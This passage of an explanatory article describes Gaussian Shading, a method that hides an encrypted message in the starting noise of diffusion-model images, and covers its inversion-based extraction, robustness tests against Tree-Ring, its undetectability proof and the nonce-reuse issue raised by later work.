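# Gaussian Shading: a watermark in the starting noise of diffusion-generated images

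## Starting noise, inversion and the Tree-Ring watermark

Gaussian Shading is a method for watermarking images generated by diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers and turns it into a picture step by step. Gaussian Shading hides an encrypted message in those random numbers, and someone who has the model and the secret key can later recover the message from the picture. Zijin Yang, Kai Zeng, Kejiang Chen, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and Han Fang of the National University of Singapore presented the method in 2024 at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences.

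A watermark here is a signal in an image that a program can detect but a viewer normally cannot see. Earlier watermarks for diffusion models all lowered picture quality, required extra training, or made the model's output less random. In *Gaussian Shading*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that an operator can mark every image without making the model any worse, and they offer a proof. They call such a watermark "performance-lossless", meaning that no efficient test can distinguish watermarked images from the model's ordinary ones.

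### The operator, the thief and the user with something to hide

One of the paper's motivating cases is a synthetic picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. A verified Twitter account named Bloomberg Feed posted it in May 2023, several media accounts passed it on, and the stock market briefly reacted. Yang and colleagues use a scenario with four people to describe what a watermark should do about such cases. Alice, the operator, trains a model and offers it through an online interface without publishing its code or weights (the numbers learned in training). Carol never uses the service, but she takes images that Alice's model has generated and claims the copyright. Bob and Trudy are customers. Bob follows the rules, while Trudy makes deepfakes and infringing pictures and then edits them to hide their origin.

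Against Carol, Alice needs detection, which means deciding whether an image carries her watermark. She can use the same mark in every image, and finding it also shows that the picture is artificial. Against Trudy, she needs attribution, which the paper calls traceability. She gives each customer a different message and compares the one she extracts from an offending image with her database of customers. Detection takes a single bit, yes or no, while telling a million customers apart takes at least 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million, and more if editing can corrupt some of the bits.

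Only Alice can run either check, because reading the watermark requires her model. This gives some protection, since an attacker without the model cannot use it to study the watermark, but a newspaper or court that wants to verify an image has to ask Alice. The private model is an assumption about deployment that the experiments did not reproduce. They used versions 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download.

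### From starting noise to picture

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling images. The trainer mixes each image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (random numbers that follow the bell curve) in varying proportions,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1, an almost clean image, to nearly 0, almost pure noise. A neural network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. Generation runs the other way: start from pure noise, let the network estimate the noise, remove part of it, and repeat until a clean image remains.

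Running the diffusion process on every pixel takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore ran it in a compressed representation called the latent space. They first trained an encoder network to compress pictures, dropping imperceptible detail but keeping what matters to the eye, and a decoder network to restore them. The diffusion model then works only on compressed arrays, and a single pass through the decoder turns the final array into a picture. Extra layers in the denoising network take in the text prompt, which steers each step.

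In the versions of Stable Diffusion that Yang and colleagues used, a picture is 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers. The compressed array has four layers of 64 by 64, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. To make an image, the program first draws 16,384 numbers independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). This array is the starting noise, which papers usually call the initial latent. In the paper's experiments, the program then denoises the array in 50 steps, and the decoder turns the result into a picture.

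The starting noise strongly influences the final image. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generated images from the same starting noise with different numbers of steps and found that most high-level features stayed the same. Images made in 20 steps closely resembled those made in 1,000, differing mainly in the details. A signal in the starting noise can therefore influence the composition of the image, where light retouching does not easily remove it.

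### Running the generator backwards

To read such a signal, the operator has to recover the starting noise from the finished picture. The first widely used diffusion samplers rule this out because they add fresh random noise at every step, so the picture no longer has a unique origin. Song and colleagues introduced a sampler, known as DDIM after their paper's title, that leaves out the fresh noise. With the model and its settings fixed, each array then determines the next, so the starting noise determines the picture.

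A single step of DDIM has the form

$$x_{t-1} = m_t x_t + n_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t),$$

where $m_t$ and $n_t$ are known constants and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction. Going backwards means solving for the noisier array $x_t$ when only the cleaner $x_{t-1}$ is at hand:

$$m_t x_t = x_{t-1} - n_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

The unknown $x_t$ appears on both sides of the equation because the network takes it as input. DDIM inversion instead gives the network the known array, $x_{t-1}$, and assumes that neighbouring arrays are similar enough to produce nearly the same prediction. This assumption is more accurate when the steps are smaller. When Song and colleagues inverted small photographs and then regenerated them, the average squared error per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 500.

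But that experiment measured how well inversion recovered the image, whereas a watermark detector needs the starting noise. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generated images of faces, bedrooms and churches from known starting noise and compared several inversion methods against the true values. The existing methods rebuilt the images reasonably well but predicted the starting noise poorly. Most of the error arises in the first backward steps, nearest the clean image, where the assumption that predictions at adjacent steps are nearly equal fails badly even if the whole process has 1,000 steps. Their models worked directly on pixels and took no prompts, so the error may differ in size for Stable Diffusion.

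In practice, inversion has other sources of error. The operator must first run the image through the encoder, which does not exactly undo the decoder. The operator also usually does not know the prompt, because people share images without it, so Yang and colleagues invert with an empty prompt. They also generate images with a more accurate sampler than the one they invert, which works because both approximate the same differential equation.

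Inversion works without the prompt, probably because at high noise levels the array is almost all noise, so the network's best prediction is close to the array itself whatever the prompt is. The prompt matters more at lower noise levels, and leaving it out makes inversion less accurate. Detection still works because it needs only a statistical trace spread over many of the 16,384 values, not the exact values themselves.

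### Three places to put a watermark

Yang and colleagues sort the existing watermarks for diffusion models into three families, according to where the mark enters.

The oldest approach adds the watermark to the finished picture. DwtDct, one of three methods that Stable Diffusion officially uses, breaks the picture into frequency components and adjusts some of them to encode bits. It works on images from any source, but it lowers their quality because it alters them directly. Making the watermark stronger helps it survive editing but also makes the damage more visible.

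A second family of methods builds the watermark into the model by fine-tuning (further training). In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder so that every picture it produces contains a fixed string of bits, which a separately trained network can read. The picture needs no alteration afterwards, but the method requires additional computation and changes the model, and each new string requires another round of fine-tuning. Longer strings can also be difficult to train for. When Yang and colleagues tried to train the reading network for 256 bits, to match their own method, training did not converge, so they used the published 48-bit version instead.

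The third option is to choose the starting noise, without altering the finished picture or the model. This needs no training and adds almost no computation at generation time. Tree-Ring was the first prominent example, and it is the method Gaussian Shading most directly tries to improve on.

### How Tree-Ring works

In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) embed their watermark in the Fourier transform of the starting noise. A Fourier transform expresses a grid of numbers as a sum of waves and records the strength of each wave in a second grid. Long waves are near the centre of the second grid and short waves are towards its edge. Waves at the same distance from the centre have the same wavelength but run in different directions.

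The operator draws ordinary starting noise, transforms it, and overwrites a circular area around the centre with a fixed pattern, the key. The operator then transforms the result back into an array that still looks like noise and generates the image from it as usual. To test an image, the operator inverts it with an empty prompt, transforms the recovered noise, and measures the average distance between the values in the circular area and the key. A distance below a set threshold counts as a detection. The operator can also convert the distance into a P-value, the probability that an image without the watermark would match the key this closely by chance.

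Wen and colleagues tried three kinds of key. The simplest, all zeros, survives several kinds of editing, but Gaussian noise would never produce a region of zeros, and there is only one such key. The second kind consists of random values, drawn once from the distribution that the overwritten values would have followed. It disturbs the noise least and allows many keys, but loses the protection against edits such as rotation. The third kind, which gives the method its name, consists of concentric rings, each with a single random value throughout. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves rings of constant value unchanged.

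All of these keys change the distribution of the starting noise. With zeros or rings, the change is visible in a single array, because independent random values would not all agree along a circle. Yang and colleagues chose the version with random values for their comparison because it comes closest to their own goal. A single array may not reveal this kind of key, but the key stays the same from image to image, while true noise is new each time. Averaging the starting noise of a thousand ordinary images therefore gives values close to zero, whereas the key remains in the average of a thousand Tree-Ring images. Fixing the key also excludes some of the starting noise the model would otherwise use. This has little effect on picture quality, but according to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), attackers can exploit the regularity.

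Tree-Ring's other shortcoming is its limited capacity. The detector tests only whether a picture matches a given key. An operator could in principle issue one key per customer and test a picture against all of them, but Wen and colleagues left open how many keys the method could support and whether every user could have one. Later work on a variant called RingID, summarised in *Hidden in the Noise*, found that Tree-Ring does not distinguish well between keys, so few are usable. The method can therefore deal with Carol, but it supports too few keys to find Trudy.

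### A message that looks like noise

One remedy for Tree-Ring's repeating pattern is encryption, which can make the pattern look new and random for every image while keeping it readable to the operator. A stream cipher expands a secret key, a short string of random bits, into a much longer random-looking sequence called the keystream. It then flips each bit of the message wherever the keystream has a 1. Flipping the same bits again restores the message. Two messages must never share a keystream, because anyone could then combine the two encrypted versions to cancel it out and learn where the messages differ. The cipher therefore also takes a nonce, or "number used once", which does not have to be secret and makes the same key produce a different keystream each time. Gaussian Shading uses ChaCha20, a common stream cipher whose output no known efficient program can distinguish from random bits.

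Disguising encrypted bits as ordinary randomness is an older idea than diffusion models. It comes from steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a message. The standard example is two prisoners who plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) formalizes this as a mathematical game. The warden can sample as many ordinary letters as he likes. He then gets access to a source that sends either ordinary letters or letters hiding messages he chose, and he has to decide which. The scheme is secure if no warden with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing.

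Hopper and colleagues also proved that a simple scheme meets this standard. To send a bit, the prisoner draws ordinary letters until a secret keyed function of one equals that bit, then sends that letter. A warden who could tell these letters from ordinary ones could also break the cryptography behind the function. The proof needs a perfect source of ordinary letters, which they called the weakest point of all their constructions, and nobody has such a source for natural photographs.

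Generative models supply one, since their output is by definition whatever the model produces. Chen, Zhou and colleagues at USTC took this step in *When Provably Secure Steganography Meets Generative Models* (2018); Kejiang Chen, Zhang and Yu co-wrote both that paper and *Gaussian Shading*. They cut the Gaussian distribution into intervals of equal probability, let the encrypted bits select an interval, and drew random numbers until one fell inside it. Encrypted bits select every interval equally often, so the resulting array follows the same Gaussian distribution as ordinary input, and the generator's output looks ordinary. Recovering the message was harder. For some types of generator, they had to train a separate extraction network. Other types were exactly reversible, but the message could be recovered exactly only if the channel left the image unchanged.

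Diffusion models offered a compromise in which inversion replaces a trained extractor but recovers the noise with errors. A watermark also has to withstand edits by people like Trudy, which the prisoners' letters did not face in the basic game. It has less need for secrecy, since Alice may be happy to announce that all her images are marked. Yang and colleagues still kept the steganographers' definition because, if no efficient test can separate marked images from unmarked ones, no efficient test of picture quality can either.

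## How Gaussian Shading writes and reads a message

### Writing the message

Gaussian Shading stores its message in the signs of the numbers that make up the starting noise. The size of each number is still random, but the message and a secret key determine whether it is positive or negative. In Yang and colleagues' default setup, the message has 256 bits and the noise has 16,384 numbers, so each bit can be stored in 64 of them.

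The message fills an eight-by-eight block in each of the four layers. The operator first repeats this block eight times across and eight times down, so that every number in the array has its own bit.

The signs would not look like random noise if they followed this repeating pattern, so the operator encrypts all 16,384 bits with the stream cipher ChaCha20. The cipher combines each of the 64 copies of a message bit with a separate keystream bit, which flips about half of the copies and hides the repetition. Each image gets its own keystream because the operator uses a new nonce each time.

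Each encrypted bit then selects one half of the bell curve, the negative half for 0 and the positive half for 1. To draw a number from that half, the program picks a random $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ppf}\!\left(\frac{u+i}{2^l}\right).$$

Here $l$ is the number of bits that each number carries, which is 1 by default, and $i$ is the encrypted value, 0 or 1. ppf is the quantile function of the standard Gaussian. For example, $\mathrm{ppf}(0.65)$ is the value that 65% of draws fall below. This formula needs only one draw, whereas the 2018 steganography scheme from USTC kept drawing numbers until one landed in the right interval.

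Suppose the message bit is 1, the keystream bit is 0 and $u$ is 0.3. The encrypted bit is 1, so the formula gives $\mathrm{ppf}((0.3+1)/2) = \mathrm{ppf}(0.65)$, or about 0.39. If the keystream bit is 1 instead, the encrypted bit is 0 and the result is $\mathrm{ppf}(0.15)$, about −1.04. Because the same message bit can produce a positive or a negative number, someone without the keystream can learn nothing about the message bit from the sign. Once the array is full, the model generates a picture from it in the usual way.

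### Reading it back

To read the message, the operator encodes the picture, inverts it with an empty prompt and reads each recovered number as 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Decrypting these bits with the same keystream gives 64 copies of the message, possibly with errors. The operator then sets each message bit to 1 if more than half of its copies are 1, and to 0 otherwise.

The message can be read correctly even when inversion is quite inaccurate. If the 0.39 from the example comes back as 0.12, its sign is still right and the copy decrypts to 1. If it comes back as −0.05, that copy is wrong, but a majority vote over all 64 copies can still give the right bit.

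If the copies err independently, each with probability $q$, the chance that the vote gets a message bit wrong is

$$\sum_{j=33}^{64}\binom{64}{j}q^j(1-q)^{64-j}+\frac{1}{2}\binom{64}{32}q^{32}(1-q)^{32}.$$

The last term covers ties, which cause an error only when the true bit is 1. The formula assumes that half the message bits are 1. Fewer than 0.1% of message bits come out wrong when 70% of the signs are correct, and about 5% when 60% are correct.

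Voting corrects real errors less well than it would correct independent ones. In *OSI*, Yuwei Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran Gaussian Shading without any copies, which shows how many signs survive before voting. The survival rate was 86% for undamaged pictures and averaged 66% over nine kinds of damage. If errors were independent, a 66% survival rate would leave about 0.4% of message bits wrong after a vote among 64 copies, but they measured 2.7%. Part of the gap arises because error rates are much higher for some pictures and some kinds of damage than for others. Errors also cluster. In *Gaussian Shannon*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) found patches of the array where a large share of the signs were wrong.

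Yang and colleagues tested a case that comes closer to independence. They inverted watermarked pictures, flipped a random share of the recovered values, generated new pictures from the result and tried to read the message again. They could still read it reliably when they flipped less than about 40% of the values.

Inversion requires a sampler that adds no fresh noise. Yang and colleagues tested five common samplers of this kind, and bit accuracy on damaged pictures was between 96% and 97% with each. The operator does not need to know how many steps generation took. Accuracy on undamaged pictures stayed above 99.9% when generation and inversion each used anywhere from 10 to 100 steps.

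The guidance scale, which controls how strictly the model follows the prompt, has a larger effect on the raw signs. Yuwei Chen and colleagues found that the share of correct signs in undamaged pictures fell from 93% at a scale of 1 to 83% at a scale of 10. Voting makes up for this loss, and Yang and colleagues still read more than 99.9% of message bits correctly at scales from 2 to 18.

### How many matching bits count as a detection

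An ordinary picture also yields 256 bits when the operator runs it through this procedure. Decryption scrambles them, so each one matches the operator's message with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 8. If the operator accepts a picture with more than $\tau$ matches, the false positive rate is

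$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{2^{256}}\sum_{j=\tau+1}^{256}\binom{256}{j}.$$

For a rate below one in a million, $\tau$ has to be 166, so the picture needs at least 167 matching bits, or 65%.

Attribution involves one comparison per customer, and each is another chance of a false match. With $N$ customers the rate becomes

$$1-(1-\mathrm{FPR}(\tau))^N \approx N\cdot\mathrm{FPR}(\tau).$$

To keep the chance of a false match below one in a million with a million customers, the operator needs at least 184 matching bits, or 72%. This is only 17 more than a single customer requires, because the tails of the binomial distribution fall steeply. If several messages pass the threshold, the operator picks the one with the most matches. Confusing two customers is unlikely, because even among a million random messages, the closest to any given one typically differs from it in about 90 bits.

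Yang and colleagues checked these formulas on 50,000 real photographs, and the measured rates closely followed the predicted curves. That sample is too small to directly confirm a rate of one in a million for a single message. Li (2026), in *RAIN*, came closer to doing so by comparing bits from unmarked generated pictures with stored messages a million times for each of ten conditions. With ordinary 50-step inversion, seven of the ten million comparisons gave a false positive, and the target rate would allow ten.

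### Tests on damaged pictures

Yang and colleagues compared Gaussian Shading with five other watermarks on three versions of Stable Diffusion, using 1,000 pictures per method. They damaged the pictures in nine ways, most of them plainly visible, and set the false positive rate at one in a million. Gaussian Shading detected between 99.6% and 99.8% of the damaged pictures, depending on the version. It read about 97% of the message bits correctly from damaged pictures, compared with 99.99% from undamaged ones.

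Stricter thresholds lowered detection rates only slightly. At a false positive rate of one in ten trillion, the detection rate was still at least 99% for eight kinds of damage and 95% for changes in brightness. To test attribution, the team generated 10,000 pictures for 1,000 customers and searched a million messages for each picture's owner. They found the right customer almost every time under seven kinds of damage, and 95.5% of the time under changes in brightness, the worst case.

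Tree-Ring detected nearly as many pictures as Gaussian Shading under seven kinds of damage, but it missed almost all pictures with added Gaussian noise or altered brightness. The table gives the share of pictures detected on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1.

| Damage | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.997 / 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 / 0.997 |
| Random crop | 0.997 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
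| Random drop (part of the picture removed) | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.998 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Median filter | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.972 / 0.986 / 0.994 | 1.000 / 0.998 / 0.997 |
| Shrinking and restoring | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.000 / 0.006 / 0.077 | 0.996 / 0.995 / 0.995 |
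| Brightness | 0.084 / 0.089 / 0.092 | 0.974 / 0.991 / 0.979 |
| Average of the nine rows | 0.783 / 0.787 / 0.795 | 0.997 / 0.998 / 0.996 |

The Tree-Ring averages in the last row differ from the published ones. Yang and colleagues give 0.894, 0.898 and 0.906 in both the paper and its supplement, but their nine rows average 0.78 to 0.80. They probably added the result for undamaged pictures to the sum and still divided by nine, which reproduces the published figures exactly. The same error raises the detection averages of three other rival methods but not Gaussian Shading's. Gaussian Shading's lead over Tree-Ring is therefore about 20 percentage points, twice what Yang and colleagues claimed.

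Tree-Ring's failure rate also depends on the threshold. *FARI* (Jindong Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), another paper from USTC, tested Tree-Ring at a looser false positive rate of one in a thousand. Tree-Ring then detected 96% to 97% of pictures with altered brightness and 64% to 73% of those with Gaussian noise. Brightness changes are therefore hardly a problem for an operator who can tolerate that many false alarms, but noise still is.

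The Stable Signature, which builds a fixed string into the decoder, kept slightly more of its bits than Gaussian Shading after cropping or dropping parts of the picture, but did no better than guessing after shrinking or blurring. RivaGAN, a neural network that marks the finished picture, had the second-best bit accuracy, at about 90%. It still detected far fewer damaged pictures than one would expect from that figure, because its message has only 32 bits and at least 30 must match to keep false positives to one in a million. Gaussian Shading's message is long enough that a picture can pass with a third of its bits wrong.

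None of the nine tests rotates the picture. Rotation is a likely weak point because decryption works position by position. If a number has moved, it is decrypted with the wrong keystream bit, and its copy of the message bit becomes random. Jindong Yang and colleagues also left rotation out of their tests, arguing that robustness to it depends more on the watermark's design than on the inversion. They cite later designs that combine Gaussian Shading with a Tree-Ring pattern to make up for this weakness.

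### Longer messages and exact recovery

The operator can make the message longer by giving each bit fewer copies. Yang and colleagues measured the cost on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Message length in bits | Copies of each bit | Bit accuracy, undamaged | Bit accuracy, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.9413 | 0.7302 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.9985 | 0.8769 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.9999 | 0.9724 |
| 64 | 256 | 1.0000 | 0.9959 |

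Yang and colleagues settled on 256 bits as a compromise. Cutting the bell curve into more than two slices can also lengthen the message, because each number then stores several bits. This works less well, since a small error in a recovered number can push it into a neighbouring slice. When they used 16 slices and 64 copies, the message reached 1,024 bits, but bit accuracy on damaged pictures was only 73%, compared with 88% for two slices and 16 copies.

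Repetition is an inefficient way to protect a message. Yuwei Chen and colleagues used information theory to calculate the most data that Gaussian Shading could carry reliably. With 66% of the signs correct, the limit is 0.077 bits per number, or about 1,250 bits for the whole array. This is nearly five times the length of the default message, although only an ideal error-correcting code would reach it.

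Zhang and colleagues replaced part of the repetition with such a code. Their method, Gaussian Shannon, expands the 256 bits to 1,024 by adding check bits that depend on the message, then copies the result 16 times. The reader first tries to correct each copy separately. If no copy passes all the checks, the reader takes a vote among the 16, which leaves few enough errors for the code to correct.

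Across seven kinds of damage, bit accuracy rose from 97% to 99%. The share of damaged pictures from which every bit was recovered correctly rose more, from 38–40% to about 97%. Both the code and the copies matter, since the share dropped to 19% when the code was used without copies.

An operator who only looks up customers in a database has little use for exact recovery, because Gaussian Shading already detected 99.9% of the damaged pictures in the same test. It matters if the message is itself a record, such as a licence with the owner's name, a date and the permitted uses, because a single wrong bit could change the meaning. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to verify pictures offline. A verifier would no longer need the database, but would still need the model and the key.

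### Faster extraction

Ordinary inversion runs the large denoising network 50 times per picture, which is a lot of computation for a platform that wants to check every upload. Three methods from 2026 invert a picture in one step. Each trains a network on pictures whose starting noise is known, and damages some of those pictures so that the network learns to handle damaged ones.

Jindong Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of extra weights for the denoising network, which the operator switches off when generating pictures. Within about 20 minutes of training on one graphics card, single-step inversion was more robust than 50-step inversion. After full training, bit accuracy on damaged pictures rose from 97.6% to 98.2%. Yuwei Chen and colleagues trained the network to predict only the signs of the numbers, not their values. This raised accuracy from 97.3% to 99.4% and cut the time per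 picture from 1.52 to 0.06 seconds, but it required far more training, about 15 hours on eight graphics cards.

Both methods still run a network with more than 860 million weights. Li argued that a much smaller one should be enough. Many different arrays of noise might lead to nearly the same picture, and a network trained to guess the noise will predict something like their average or median. That guess would be a poor reconstruction, but it is good enough if most of its signs are right. Li's extractor, RAIN, has 15 million weights and needs about 47 times less computation than either of the other one-step methods. It took 1.4 milliseconds per picture, compared with 31 to 37 for the others, although Li processed 112 pictures at a time with RAIN and only two with the others.

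Li also tested all the methods on the same 1,000 prompts. Averaged over nine kinds of damage, RAIN and 50-step inversion both had a bit accuracy of 96.2%, while *FARI* reached 97.1% and *OSI* 98.7%. RAIN is thus faster than the larger networks but less accurate. A platform could use RAIN to screen uploads and a slower method to check doubtful cases.

### Newer image models and video

The procedure works with any model that starts from Gaussian noise and uses an invertible sampler, but the signs are recovered more accurately on some models than on others. Yuwei Chen and colleagues applied Gaussian Shading to two later models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, again with 64 copies of each bit. Bit accuracy was above 99.8% for undamaged pictures from both models. For damaged pictures it was 93% on SDXL and 86% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and their one-step extractor raised these figures to 98% and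 96%. Because these models have larger starting noise, the messages were also longer, at 1,024 bits for SDXL and 4,096 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. A 256-bit message could be copied many more times.

Video adds a time dimension to the starting noise. *VideoShield* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) spread 512 bits over 16-frame clips, copying each bit within and across frames. It recovered at least 99.9% of the bits from undamaged clips made with two open models, ModelScope and Stable Video Diffusion. After damage such as compression and blur, it recovered 98.3% and 95.5%.

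Hu and colleagues also use the encrypted bits, before any voting, to detect tampering. Each bit belongs to a particular place in a particular frame, so the operator can compare the recovered signs with the original ones region by region. Agreement falls to about chance where someone has replaced part of the picture. The operator can also compare each frame with all the original frames to see whether someone has swapped, inserted or dropped any. Hu and colleagues identified the frames' original positions this way without error for ModelScope and in about 94% of cases for Stable Video Diffusion.

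## The proof of unchanged output and the keys it requires

### What the definition demands

Yang and colleagues define "performance-lossless" through a game adapted from Hopper and colleagues' definition of secure steganography. A tester, which can be any reasonably fast program, receives a picture and outputs 1 if it judges the picture watermarked and 0 if not. The tester does not have the key but may choose the hidden message. The watermark is performance-lossless if every such tester $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies

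$$\left|\Pr[\mathcal{A}(X^s)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{A}(X)=1]\right|<\mathrm{negl}(\rho).$$

$X^s$ is a watermarked picture, $X$ is an ordinary one and $\rho$ is the length of the key. "Reasonably fast" means the running time grows no faster than some power of $\rho$. The bound $\mathrm{negl}(\rho)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $\rho$, so the tester's advantage quickly becomes tiny as the key gets longer.

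### The proof by contradiction

The proof first assumes that the bits are truly random instead of encrypted. Each bit then selects either half of the bell curve with equal probability. Within the selected half, the density is $2f(z)$ because that half must hold all the probability. The overall density is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot 2f(z)=f(z)$ everywhere, which is exactly the Gaussian that ordinary starting noise follows.

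An ordinary picture is therefore equivalent to one made from random bits $r$, while a watermarked picture comes from encrypted bits $m$:

$$X=\mathcal{D}(Q(S(r))),\qquad X^s=\mathcal{D}(Q(S(m))).$$

$S$ turns bits into starting noise, $Q$ denoises it and $\mathcal{D}$ decodes the result into a picture.

Suppose that some tester could tell the two kinds of picture apart by a margin $\delta$. Anyone could then use it to tell bits encrypted with ChaCha20 from random ones by the same margin. They would take 16,384 bits of unknown origin, generate a picture from them, run the tester on it and use the result. This procedure would be fast, because generating a picture is fast. The proof assumes that no fast method can tell the bits apart this way, so the tester cannot exist.

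Quality scores count as tests too, so a program that rated watermarked pictures lower on average would break the cipher. The guarantee holds even if the tester can run the model, so Alice does not need to keep her model private.

The guarantee covers the overall distribution of the model's output, not individual pictures. A customer who repeats an old prompt with the same random seed will get a different picture once Alice switches the watermark on, because the encrypted message now sets the signs of the starting noise values. The proof does not involve inversion, so it does not establish that Alice can recover the message from a picture, whether or not someone has edited it. It also does not establish that the watermark resists deliberate removal, since an attacker can damage a watermark without being able to detect it.

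### The quality test

Yang and colleagues also measured quality on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with two common scores. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real photographs, so lower is better. CLIP-Score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. They generated ten batches of pictures with each watermark, using 5,000 pictures per batch for FID and 1,000 for CLIP-Score. They then used a t-test to compare the batch averages with those of unmarked pictures. A t-value above 2.10 counts as a significant difference.

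| Watermark | FID | t-value | CLIP-Score | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.23 | – | 0.3629 | – |
| Gaussian Shading | 25.20 | 0.36 | 0.3631 | 0.69 |
| Tree-Ring | 25.43 | 2.58 | 0.3632 | 0.83 |
| RivaGAN | 24.24 | 12.29 | 0.3611 | 4.26 |

Tree-Ring's change in FID was statistically significant but less than 1%. Neither Tree-Ring nor Gaussian Shading changed CLIP-Score significantly. RivaGAN has by far the largest t-value for FID even though its FID is better than that of unmarked pictures, so the test detects any change, whether or not it is harmful.

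The claim that Gaussian Shading leaves output unchanged has to rest on the proof, because the method's low t-value is weak evidence for it. The batches varied enough that a measured FID difference below about 0.19 would not have been statistically significant. The data are compatible with a true increase of up to about 0.16, which is not far from the 0.20 measured for Tree-Ring.

### One picture or many

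The tester in the proof sees only one picture, but a real customer can generate thousands. Gunn, Zhao and Song pointed out this gap in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. In *Towards a Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025) worked out what is needed to close it.

The gap matters if the operator uses the same key and nonce twice. Two pictures with the same message then start from noise with identical signs, and only the sizes of the numbers differ. Each picture looks ordinary on its own, but a tester can invert both and compare the recovered signs. For unrelated pictures, the signs agree in about half of the 16,384 positions. If inversion recovers 86% of the signs correctly, as Yuwei Chen and colleagues measured, the signs of these two pictures agree in about three quarters of the positions.

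Thietke and colleagues replaced the original game with a stricter one from cryptography, known as IND$-CPA. The tester first requests as many watermarked pictures as it likes, choosing the message and nonce for each. It then names a final message and nonce and receives either a picture with that watermark or one made from random bits, and has to say which. If it can repeat a nonce, it wins almost every time by comparing signs. If it has to use a new nonce each time, the pictures it has already seen do not help, because ChaCha20's output for a new nonce still looks random. With $q$ earlier pictures, its chance of winning is at most

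$$\frac12+\frac12(q+1)\,\mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ is the key length. This is still practically a coin toss. The repaired proof thus covers any realistic number of pictures, provided that the operator uses a fresh nonce for every one.

Reusing a nonce also makes the pictures more alike. Thietke and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look. The average score was 0.630 for unmarked pictures and 0.627 for watermarked ones with fresh nonces, but only 0.547 with a reused nonce. Gunn and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.757 to 0.650, when they generated 100 pictures for each of ten prompts. One prompt asked for a rose breaking through a cube of ice, and with a fixed key the flower was in the same place every time.

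The effect can be larger in models with less starting noise. In *Watermarking Diffusion Graph Models*, Renyi Yang (2024) applied Gaussian Shading to a molecule generator that starts from only 500 numbers. When all 30,000 samples used the same key and nonce, the share of valid and unique molecules fell from 98% to 57%.

The code that Zijin Yang and colleagues released does not have this problem, because it draws a new key and a new nonce for each picture. Their quality figures therefore apply to the secure version. Gunn and colleagues tested a fixed key, arguing that this was the intended use, and reported that Gaussian Shading lowers quality, with FID rising from 63.5 to 69.9 on one set of prompts. Both results can be right, because they come from different ways of running the same method.

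The original team later repeated its quality test with a fixed key and got t-values of 1.01 for FID and 1.47 for CLIP-Score, neither of which is significant. The test did not detect the flaw visible in the pictures of the rose, probably because varied prompts hid the similarity.

### What fresh nonces cost

In ordinary messaging, the sender attaches the nonce to the encrypted text. This is harder with an image watermark because the nonce would have to survive editing, and the obvious way to protect it, repeating its bits across the starting noise, would create a pattern that a tester could find. Thietke and colleagues conclude that the operator has to store every nonce and try all of them each time a picture is checked.

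A service that has generated a billion pictures needs only 12 gigabytes to store the nonces, at 96 bits each. Searching them is the larger burden. To check a single picture, the operator inverts it once, then generates a separate 16,384-bit keystream for each stored nonce, or about two terabytes in total.

Every nonce also adds a chance of a false match. If the operator records which customer each nonce belongs to, a billion nonces require a billion comparisons. Keeping the overall false positive rate at one in a million then requires 191 matching bits out of 256, compared with 167 for a single comparison. Gaussian Shading meets this threshold on most damaged pictures, since it reads about 97% of their bits correctly.

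### A code that needs no nonce

Gunn and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the stream cipher with a pseudorandom error-correcting code, a type of code that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024. The code's output looks random to anyone without the key, and the same key can be used for every picture.

The key contains a long list of secret parity checks. In most of the experiments, each check names three positions in the starting noise and requires the bits there to add up to an even number. There are nearly 16,000 checks, hidden among more than 700 billion possible sets of three positions. To mark a picture, the operator

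1. picks a random string of bits that satisfies all the checks,
2. flips just under 2% of the bits at random, so that nobody can find the checks by simple algebra,
3. combines the result with a fixed random mask, and
4. uses the final bits as the signs of the starting noise, leaving the sizes random as in Gaussian Shading.

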